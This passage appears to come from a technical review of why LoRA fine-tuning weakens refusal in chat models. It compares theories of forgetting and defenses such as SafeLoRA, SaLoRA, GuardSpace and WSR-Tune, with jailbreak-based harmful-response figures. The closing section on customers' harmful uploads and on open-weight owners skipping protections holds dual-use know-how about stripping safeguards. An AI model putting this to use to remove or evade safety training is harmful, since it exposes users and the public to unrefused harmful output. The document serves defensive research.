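LoRA adds an update of rank at most r to the old weights, Θ_old. The theory assumes that the two tasks' signals lie in perpendicular directions, so for the new task, Θ_old responds only to noise. An update can reduce the new loss by building up Θ_new or by cancelling parts of Θ_old that turn noise into errors. By the low-rank approximation theorem that Zeng and Lee also used, the best use of each rank is to build the strongest remaining direction of Θ_new or cancel the strongest remaining direction of Θ_old.

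Building takes priority if the noise is weak enough, which is another of the assumptions. Suppose that the new task needs r_new ranks. Training then has Δ = r − r_new ranks left over, the overshoot, and it uses all of them to cancel the strongest directions of the old skill. Apart from a term that vanishes as the noise gets weaker, the loss on the old task is

s²(σ₁² + … + σ_Δ²) ≤ C × Δ/D

where s is now the strength of the old task's signal, the σ's are the singular values of Θ_old, from the largest down, and D is its stable rank, which the paper calls intrinsic dimension. The inequality holds because σ₁² is 1/D of the total of all the squared singular values, and none of the canceled directions is stronger than that.

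With an overshoot of 8 and an intrinsic dimension of 118.5, the bound is 8/118.5, or 6.8% of C. At a dimension of 15.5, it is 52%. At 1.2, it is 667%, which gives no protection because a loss of C already means the skill is gone. Xue and Mirzasoleiman ran simulations with these three dimensions. A wide range of ranks kept both losses low at 118.5, only a narrow range did at 15.5, and no rank did at 1.2.

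They also prove that the loss is at least C × Δ divided by the ordinary rank of Θ_old, so in this model surplus rank always does some damage. If the old skill consists of 100 equally strong directions, an overshoot of 8 causes a loss of exactly 8% of C. If the old skill is the lopsided rank-16 matrix with a stable rank of 1.04, canceling just one direction causes a loss of 96% of C. An adapter with exactly the rank the new task needs has no overshoot and leaves the old skill almost intact, while full fine-tuning eventually erases it.

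These results describe training that has fully converged. For full fine-tuning, the paper also gives the path to convergence. Each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 2ηs² in the new task's signal directions and by 1 − 2ην² in its noise directions, where η is the learning rate and s is now the new task's signal strength. With η = 0.1, s = 1 and ν = 0.01, the error on the new task shrinks by 20% per step. After 50 steps it is practically gone, while the old weights have shrunk by only 0.1%. Halving the old weights would take about 35,000 steps.

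So even full fine-tuning could learn the new task and stop while the old skill is still intact. LoRA's training path has no such simple formula, but the pressure to cancel old directions is just as weak. In this model, the old skill disappears because training continues long after the new task is learned, and a developer can stop training sooner.

### Refusal as the earlier skill

Xue and Mirzasoleiman apply their theory only to a model that already reasons well and then learns to refuse. Their formula also allows refusal to be the old skill and an ordinary task the new one, but they don't extend their claim to that case.

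If refusal has an intrinsic dimension near 1, as the experiments with single directions suggest, the extended theorem gives it almost no protection against surplus rank. At a dimension of 1.2, the bound for one surplus rank is 83% of C. An adapter with the right rank would be harmless, but a slightly higher rank could eliminate refusal.

There are good reasons not to take this literally. A chat model's weights hold many earlier skills, and in the theory, surplus rank cancels the strongest directions first, whichever skill they serve. If refusal's directions are weaker than those for grammar or general knowledge, the model should lose grammar or knowledge first. In practice, it usually loses refusal first. The assumption that the signals are perpendicular is also doubtful, since harmful and ordinary requests are both written in normal language and share many features.

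There is little evidence about the theory in its original setting. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested it by training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model without special reasoning training, to refuse harmful requests. They measured its older abilities with three language-understanding tests. LoRA no longer gave a favorable balance between safety and those abilities. They suggest that following instructions is a simpler skill than reasoning and so has a lower intrinsic dimension. That fits the theory, but they didn't measure the dimension of either skill, and the model was also much smaller than the reasoning models for which LoRA had worked.

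Another of their experiments nearly tests the mechanism. In the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, they took rank-4 refusal adapters and removed the part of each update that lay in the 64 strongest input and output directions of the original weights. If the adapter was using spare rank to cancel the strongest old directions, removing that part should have restored the lost reasoning. The removal also weakened refusal, so they enlarged the remaining update by up to 25% to compensate. The balance between refusal and performance improved on maths and science, improved slightly on one programming test and worsened slightly on another. These modest gains suggest that this cancellation explains at most a small part of the loss.

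*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* reports results that conflict with the overshoot theorem, which predicts that larger ranks should make a model lose more of its earlier abilities. When the researchers trained adapters to refuse, very small ranks reduced general performance slightly more than larger ranks did, and very large ranks weakened the safety gain. The effects were slight, so this is only a mild objection.

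### Bounds that limit the damage

Chen, Shen and colleagues analyze two strategies for protecting safety during fine-tuning. One adds safety examples to the task data. Companies often don't publish their safety data, so the developer uses a substitute, and training minimizes

task loss + w × loss on the substitute safety data

where w sets how much safety counts. The safety gap is the difference between the model's loss on the original safety data and the lowest possible loss. The capability gap is the same difference for the task.

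They prove that the safety gap is at most of order 1/w, plus terms that grow as the prompts and answers in the substitute data differ more from those in the original data. A large w therefore helps only as far as the substitute data resembles the original.

The bound on the capability gap depends on context overlap, meaning prompts that can occur in both the safety data and the task data:

capability gap ≤ w × Σₓ p(x)K(x)

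The sum runs over the shared prompts, p(x) is a prompt's share of the safety data, and K(x) measures how much the desired answers differ. If shared prompts make up 10% of the safety data, K is 0.2 for each of them, and w is 0.5, the gap is at most 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01. With no shared prompts, the gap is zero for any w. A developer with the original safety data could then bring both gaps close to zero by making w very large. These theorems give conditions under which the trade-off disappears.

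The proof compares the trained model with a hypothetical one that gives ideal task answers to task prompts and ideal safety answers to all other prompts. This requires one set of weights that can produce both kinds of answer, but the paper's assumptions ensure only that the model can produce each kind separately. A small adapter might lack the capacity for both, so a higher rank could help, even though rank doesn't appear in the theorem.

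The other strategy keeps the weights within a distance R of the original model, which makes the loss landscape important. The safety gap grows by at most L × R, where L is the steepness of the safety loss near the original weights. The task loss falls by at least

‖g‖²/(2M)

where g is the task gradient at the start and M limits how sharply that gradient can change. The proof takes a step of length ‖g‖/M, so R has to be at least that large. The theorem omits this condition, and as stated it guarantees an improvement even at R = 0, where the model can't change at all.

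With the condition added, the two bounds can be combined. If ‖g‖ is 2 and M is 10, R must be at least 0.2, and the task loss falls by at least 0.2. The safety gap then grows by at most 0.02 if L is 0.1, but by as much as 1 if L is 5. The bounds therefore guarantee that the model can learn something safely when the safety loss is flat, but when it is steep they neither guarantee this nor prove that damage will follow.

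The experiments used general instructions as the safety data and didn't measure refusal. Chen, Shen and colleagues first trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on these instructions, which came from Orca. They then trained rank-16 adapters on the query and value matrices for new tasks, while trying to keep the loss on Orca low. Substitute answers written by GPT-4, which had also written Orca's answers, worked better than an older model's answers to the same prompts. The capability gap was smallest when the new task was editing code, whose prompts are unlike Orca's, and larger when it was Alpaca, whose prompts are similar. Keeping the weights close to the original ones limited task learning more than adding safety examples did.

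The direction of these results matches the theorems. However, the bound depends only on prompts that can occur in both datasets, so according to the theorem, similarity between prompts alone shouldn't matter. Models probably generalize from one prompt to similar ones, which the theorem doesn't model.

### What each theory predicts as rank rises

Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, offers another prediction, that rank hardly affects forgetting when two tasks' gradients lie in very different directions. The proposed formula is

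forgetting = a(1 − cos²θ) + b

where θ is the smallest angle between the two sets of gradient directions, and a and b are fitted constants. In artificial tasks, forgetting varied by less than 1% between ranks 1 and 32.

Results on real tasks gave weaker support. At ranks 4, 8 and 16, a small image model forgot 8.6%, 13.5% and 12.7%, and a small text model forgot 8.8%, 11.1% and 10.8%. Steele describes this as approximate independence from rank, but three ranks and a few seeds are too few to establish it. The fitted value of a is also positive, so forgetting grows as the tasks move further apart. Defenses based on perpendicular updates assume the opposite. None of the experiments involved refusal.

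| Theory | Cause of the damage | Effect of a higher rank | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues | The training path bends into sensitive directions | No prediction | Lower bound for early training, with a gap in the proof |
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman, with refusal as the old skill | Surplus rank cancels strong old directions | None until the rank exceeds the task's need, then growing damage | Upper and lower bounds in a linear model |
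| Chen, Shen and colleagues | Conflicting answers to shared prompts, or a steep safety loss | No stated prediction, but more capacity could help | Upper bounds |
| Steele | The angle between the tasks' gradients | Almost none when the angle is large | Formula fitted to experiments |

Only the overshoot theory supports the idea that extra capacity is itself dangerous. It predicts that damage grows with surplus rank, meaning rank beyond what the task needs, so a simple task should do more damage than a complicated one at the same rank. The existing evidence suggests the opposite. In the rank-16 adapters that Cao and colleagues trained, school maths did much less damage to refusal than the more varied Alpaca data. If maths needs less rank than Alpaca, the maths adapters lost less refusal despite having more surplus rank. But nobody has measured how much rank either dataset needs, so this result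 doesn't conclusively refute the theory.

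## Can an adapter reach the same task performance with refusal intact?

An adapter can sometimes learn its task about equally well with refusal almost intact. In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on maths problems mixed with some harmful examples, with and without a fixed filter on the adapter's inputs. The filter cut the harmful-response rate from 52.0% to 3.6%, while maths accuracy fell only from 28.6% to 28.0%. Both adapters had the same rank, so rank can't explain the difference. Other protective methods look about as good in their developers' own tests, but some have done much worse in other researchers' tests.

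Protective methods directly test the intrinsic explanation, which holds that learning the task requires some loss of refusal. If two adapters had the same rank, placement and task score but only one weakened refusal, that single clear case would show that the task didn't require the loss. A method's failure to preserve refusal would be much weaker evidence that the loss is required, because a better method might succeed.

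### Correcting a finished adapter

SafeLoRA, introduced in *Safe LoRA* (2024), edits an adapter after training and needs no extra data. It treats each adapted matrix separately:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's to get V, which stands for what chat training added.
2. Multiply the adapter's update ΔW by C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the Frobenius norm.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between CΔW and ΔW. If it is below a chosen threshold, replace ΔW with CΔW.

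An exact projection, like the one Ao and colleagues used for pruning, keeps some directions at full size and removes the others. SafeLoRA's C is about 250 times faster to compute, but it multiplies each output direction by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is V's singular value for that direction. If V has singular values of 0.5 and 0.1, then ‖V‖ is about 0.51, and C shrinks the first direction to 49% of its size and the second to 2%. Part of SafeLoRA's benefit may therefore come from making the update smaller, as Lee and colleagues found for a related method.

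SafeLoRA's developers trained rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless dialogue summaries with plain LoRA raised its task score from 34% to 49.6%, but also raised the share of harmful requests the model didn't refuse from 3.0% to 9.7%. After SafeLoRA, the figures were 51.0% and 3.9%, so the model kept its task improvement and regained most of the lost refusal.

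SafeLoRA had a larger effect after Alpaca training, cutting unrefused requests from 86.7% to 6.7%, but this result is harder to interpret. The conversation score rose from 5.1 to 5.6, while the original model scored 6.3. Alpaca training had not improved the model's score on this test, so SafeLoRA may have just moved the model back toward the original. The study left Llama-3-8B out of the Alpaca test because, at a suitable learning rate, its unrefused requests rose by only about 3%. A higher learning rate weakened refusal more but also made the model much less useful, which fits the incidental explanation.

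### Restricting the adapter during training

SaLoRA and GuardSpace (Zhang and colleagues' method) limit what an adapter can learn, SaLoRA by restricting the adapter's outputs and GuardSpace by restricting its inputs.

*SaLoRA* starts from about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses. It records each matrix's outputs on them and finds the 32 strongest output directions, which form the columns of a matrix U. From these it builds a fixed safety module,

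C = I − UUᵀ

and the adapted layer computes W′x + CBAx. Only B and A change during training. Whatever they learn, C removes the part that lies in the 32 protected directions.

The module makes training harder, so SaLoRA doesn't start B at zero. It builds both adapter matrices from strong components of W, adjusted toward directions the task uses, and subtracts CBA from W so the model's behavior is unchanged at the start of training. With LoRA's usual starting values, SaLoRA did worse than plain LoRA on common-sense questions.

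GuardSpace relies on the same idea as *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, confining training to input directions that harmful prompts hardly use. If X holds a matrix's inputs on those prompts, the eigenvectors of XXᵀ are input directions, and their eigenvalues measure how strongly the prompts use each one. If the columns of Q are the directions with an eigenvalue of zero, the filter is

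P = QQᵀ

and the layer computes W′x + BAPx. Because PX = 0, the adapter adds nothing to the outputs for these prompts, whatever values B and A take. This carries over from layer to layer. If the first adapted layer produces the same outputs as before, the next one receives the same inputs, and so on. Ideally, the fine-tuned model processes these prompts exactly as the original did, at least until it begins to answer.

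In practice, there may be no directions with an eigenvalue of exactly zero. A matrix with 4,096 inputs has no such directions once X contains 4,096 linearly independent token vectors, and the 520 prompts that GuardSpace uses probably contain more tokens than that. The method would then have to treat very small eigenvalues as zero, which would make the protection approximate.

GuardSpace also chooses special starting values for the adapter. It multiplies W by XXᵀ, finds the singular components of the result, and uses the weakest ones, which matter least on harmful prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested the two parts separately on 1,000 training examples, 100 of them harmful:

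| Starting values | Filter | Maths accuracy | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | No | 23.8% | 56.0% |
| B at zero | Yes | 26.2% | 5.2% |
| Weak components | No | 28.6% | 52.0% |
| Weak components | Yes | 28.0% | 3.6% |

Almost all of the improvement in refusal came from the filter. The adapters in the last two rows differ only in the filter, which if anything reduces capacity, so those rows come close to the ideal test. Plain LoRA used rank 8 and GuardSpace used rank 128, so the first row isn't a comparison at equal capacity.

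The harmful-response rate also depended on the number of harmful prompts. It was 24.8% with 120 prompts and stayed between 4% and 6% with more than about 220.

### Freezing weights in a different basis

Freezing weights that matter for refusal has a poor record. WSR-Tune, a method from October 2026, tries to improve on it by first rewriting the weights in a basis that suits refusal. As *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* describes, it works in four steps:

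1. Collect a matrix's inputs H on harmful prompts paired with refusals, and find the eigenvectors of HHᵀ. They form the columns of U.
2. Rewrite the weights as W̃ = WU.
3. For each coefficient in W̃, add up the absolute gradients of the refusal loss over the safety examples. Freeze the 10% with the largest totals.
4. Train the other coefficients on the task, keeping U fixed. The ordinary weights are W = W̃Uᵀ.

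A matrix with one output and two weights shows why the basis can matter. Suppose harmful prompts give it the input (0.6, 0.8), so its output is 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂. Freezing w₂ doesn't protect this output, because training can still change it through w₁. If the weights are instead written in the basis (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), the output for harmful prompts depends only on the first coefficient, and freezing that coefficient protects it completely. Training can still change the output for other inputs through the second coefficient.

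In a first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a refusal-trained Llama-2-7B model and measured its harmful-response rate on plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. The average of the four rates was 53.84% after full fine-tuning with no weights frozen. Freezing 10%, 30% and 50% of the original weights lowered the average to 33.95%, 21.44% and 18.43%, while freezing 10% in the new basis lowered it to 14.67%. The researchers report no task scores for these runs, so some of the protected models may simply have learned less.

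The paper gives task scores for the official chat version after training on school maths. Full fine-tuning reached 41.2% accuracy with a harmful-response rate of 20.8%, while WSR-Tune reached 39.0% accuracy with a rate of 6.9%. Both models refused every plain harmful request, so the difference in harmful-response rates came entirely from jailbreaks.

The new basis may contribute little to the improvement, because applying the same freezing rule to the original weights achieved most of it, with 40.4% accuracy and a rate of 9.2%. Another variant of WSR-Tune only reordered each matrix's outputs and flipped some of their signs. In principle this doesn't affect training, but the rate was 8.4% instead of 6.9%, and accuracy differed by a percentage point. Chance could therefore explain much of the gap between the two bases.

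Freezing 1% of the coefficients protected the model as well as freezing 10%, which is also odd. Some of the protection might come from the change of basis, which alters training even with nothing frozen because AdamW adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. The researchers didn't test the new basis without freezing.

In five other chat models, WSR-Tune improved both accuracy and safety over full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning seems to have been a weak baseline in some of these tests. On harder maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached only 12.1% accuracy with full fine-tuning, compared with 25.3% with plain LoRA. Restricting a badly tuned run can improve both the task score and refusal, much as better learning rates and weight averaging did in work by Kim and colleagues.

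WSR-LoRA, the LoRA variant, initializes A and B as PiSSA does. It writes A in the new basis as AU and freezes the most sensitive 30% of entries in both AU and B. This protects refusal less precisely than WSR-Tune does, because each entry of the product BA still depends on many trainable parameters.

### Task and safety together

This table gives each method's own results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on harmless data. The safety tests differ, so the rates can be compared only within a row.

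| Method | Training data | Rank (plain, protected) | Task score (plain → protected) | Harmful-response rate (plain → protected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLoRA | Dialogue summaries | 8, 8 | 49.6 → 51.0 | 9.7% → 3.9% |
| SaLoRA | Common-sense questions | 16, 16 | 59.2 → 62.9 | 7.8% → 0.0% |
| GuardSpace | School maths | 8, 128 | 24.6 → 26.0 | 8.8% → 2.8% |
| WSR-Tune | School maths | Full fine-tuning | 41.2 → 39.0 | 20.8% → 6.9% |
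| WSR-LoRA | School maths | 16, 16 | 36.2 → 33.5 | 25.9% → 7.4% |

SafeLoRA and SaLoRA matched or exceeded plain LoRA's task score at the same rank and gave fewer harmful answers. GuardSpace used a much larger adapter than plain LoRA and still preserved more refusal, which is evidence against the idea that capacity itself causes the loss of refusal. The two WSR methods lost 2 to 3 points of accuracy on this model.

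The WSR-Tune paper also compares three of the LoRA methods with plain LoRA. All the adapters had rank 16, covered the same matrices and used the same learning rate. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the harmful-response rate averaged over plain requests and jailbreaks.

| Model and task | LoRA | SafeLoRA | SaLoRA | WSR-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, school maths | 36.2%, 25.9% | 31.1%, 8.3% | 38.7%, 30.8% | 33.5%, 7.4% |
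| Llama-2-13B, school maths | 48.6%, 21.6% | 42.3%, 3.6% | 38.4%, 17.8% | 44.8%, 3.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, medical exams | 46.0%, 16.1% | 46.0%, 14.8% | 42.1%, 25.0% | 45.2%, 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harder maths | 25.3%, 5.8% | 22.0%, 3.9% | 23.2%, 6.6% | 24.0%, 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B base with refusal training, school maths | 57.2%, 47.5% | 48.4%, 10.3% | 56.4%, 48.4% | 59.3%, 10.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, school maths | 70.7%, 12.9% | 69.3%, 4.9% | 68.2%, 11.3% | 70.8%, 5.2% |
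| Qwen2.5-7B, school maths | 71.2%, 3.1% | 73.7%, 3.2% | 70.7%, 4.4% | 73.5%, 3.0% |

The fifth row is the strongest evidence from harmless data that capacity doesn't fix the trade-off. WSR-LoRA had the same rank and placement as plain LoRA, learned slightly more maths and had less than a quarter of the harmful-response rate. The Gemma result is similar, but in the Llama-2 chat models, every method that clearly improved safety on school maths also lost accuracy. Each figure comes from one random seed, and the shared learning rate may suit some methods better than others.

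SaLoRA was less safe than plain LoRA in nine of the study's eleven comparisons at this rank. Zhang and colleagues also tried to reproduce it, got worse results than with any of their other baselines, and left it out. Both groups were promoting rival methods, so they may not have tuned SaLoRA carefully. SaLoRA's original test used 70% of a collection of harmful prompts to build the safety module and the other 30% to measure refusal, so its results might not carry over to jailbreaks or requests from other sources.

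### Independent tests of SafeLoRA

Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who proposed no method of their own, tested SafeLoRA on four harmless tasks. The table covers only the two with longer answers, because the study's safety classifier often misjudged the one-word answers from the other two. They reported the most accurate checkpoint for plain LoRA, and both the most accurate and the safest checkpoints for SafeLoRA. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of answers flagged as harmful.

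| Model and task | LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, maths | 35.8%, 11.2% | 32.7%, 7.2% | 31.1%, 5.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 68.5%, 6.9% | 67.8%, 3.2% | 49.7%, 2.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 72.8%, 8.5% | 79.1%, 6.9% | 78.1%, 6.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 76.8%, 7.0% | 81.6%, 5.9% | 71.0%, 5.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, science | 55.4%, 10.8% | 47.4%, 8.3% | 46.3%, 6.0% |
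| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.1%, 3.6% | 69.9%, 6.7% | 67.7%, 3.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 75.3%, 14.2% | 76.8%, 8.3% | 76.8%, 8.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 77.7%, 5.7% | 75.9%, 9.7% | 67.8%, 6.6% |

They conclude that SafeLoRA makes Llama models safer but consistently reduces their accuracy. Across all four tasks, the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoints of the two Llama models lost between 0 and 8 points, but the safest checkpoints sometimes lost far more. On maths, plain LoRA had raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 22.5 points, and the safest SafeLoRA version kept only 3.8 points of that gain.

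In the Qwen results, SafeLoRA improved both accuracy and safety on maths if the developer chose the most accurate checkpoint, but it reduced both for Qwen3-8B in science. It may help when plain training makes a larger update than is best for the task, and hurt when the task needs the whole update.

The comparison doesn't quite hold adapter capacity equal. The researchers chose checkpoints from several ranks, placements and training lengths, so a SafeLoRA model may have a different rank from the LoRA model it is compared with. Plain LoRA also did little damage to refusal in most of these runs, so SafeLoRA had little to repair.

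Other groups found smaller safety gains than SafeLoRA's developers did. In tests reported in *SaLoRA*, SafeLoRA lowered Llama-2-7B's harmful-response rate after Alpaca training from 23.7% to 15.7% at rank 16, and from 31.7% to 14.5% at rank 32. On the clean maths data that Zhang and colleagues used, the rate was 8.8% both before and after SafeLoRA was applied.

### Does protection weaken at higher rank?

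If capacity were the problem, refusal should become harder to protect as rank grows. *SaLoRA* has the best data on this. On the common-sense questions, its harmful-response rate was 0.0%, 1.4% and 0.7% at ranks 16, 32 and 64, compared with about 6% to 9% for plain LoRA. SaLoRA's three rates differ by one or two answers. It was also more accurate than plain LoRA at every rank. These results would be strong evidence against the intrinsic explanation if other groups could reproduce them.

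Zhang and colleagues found that GuardSpace kept harm low at ranks from 128 to 512, with little change in accuracy, but harm rose sharply at rank 1024. They suggest that at this rank the trainable part starts to include components that matter for refusal. That would be a side effect of how GuardSpace sets its starting values, since the rank also determines how much of the original matrix becomes trainable. In theory, the filter protects the prompts used to build it at any rank, so the rise probably comes from other prompts or from approximations in the filter.

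SafeLoRA used only rank 8, and WSR-LoRA used only rank 16. Nobody has shown that an adapter's extra capacity at high rank causes protection to fail, but only two of the methods have been tested for this.

### Do fixed protections stop working?

SaLoRA, GuardSpace and WSR-Tune all select what to protect before training begins. Springer and colleagues warn against this because the sensitive directions can move during training. Their warning has some support from Wei and colleagues and from Lee and colleagues, who reported failures with frozen weights and layers.

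GuardSpace largely avoids this objection for the harmful prompts it covers. Its filter, which doesn't depend on a map of sensitive weights, keeps the layer's outputs on those prompts the same however far the adapter moves, so a curved training path makes no difference. Its weakness is that a new harmful prompt may use input directions the filter leaves open.

Experiments so far give this reply some support. GuardSpace's harmful-response rate stayed near its minimum through eight passes over the data with the filter, but rose above 20% after six or seven passes without it. WSR-Tune's fixed basis also remained effective for about 1,400 training steps on school maths, well beyond the early phase that Springer and colleagues' theory describes.

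What a method freezes also seems to matter. In the WSR-Tune experiments, two other defenses, based on the safety-critical neurons and directions that Wei and colleagues had identified, lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful-response rate from 20.8% to 15.8% and 15.1%, a much smaller reduction than WSR-Tune achieved.

SafeLoRA avoids part of the objection by acting only on the finished update, although it still relies on the original difference between the chat and base models. A developer can also update the protection during training. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* describes SafeAnchor, which re-estimates its safety directions as a model learns one subject after another and adds more safety training if refusal starts to weaken. A fixed filter would be most likely to fail over a long series of tasks, which none of the four methods' main experiments included.

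### Harmless data, customers' data and open weights

A firm training on its own harmless data could use these methods to avoid much of the loss of refusal, sometimes without reducing task performance. But the methods aren't yet dependable, so the firm would have to measure both task performance and refusal on its own model. It should also check that the protected model hasn't become too cautious, which the main comparisons don't measure.

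A company that fine-tunes models for customers faces a harder case, because a customer might upload harmful examples. In a simulation of this where a fifth of the training examples were harmful, GuardSpace had a harmful-response rate of 2.4%, compared with 60.0% for plain LoRA, at nearly the same maths accuracy. After training on only harmful examples, SafeLoRA reduced the rate of unrefused requests from 95.8% to 3.0%. But it had to modify every adapted layer, and the conversation score returned almost exactly to the original model's. SafeLoRA mostly undid the training, so the result is not evidence that an adapter can learn a task and keep refusal intact. The SaLoRA and WSR-Tune experiments used only harmless training data.

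None of these results shows that refusal can survive a deliberate attempt to remove it from an open model, because whoever trains the model can leave out the filter, unfreeze the weights or skip the correction. *Safe LoRA* concedes that even when a company controls the training, users who know how the method works might find a way around it. Defenses built into a model before its release, such as PATCHER and Vaccine, are meant for open models.
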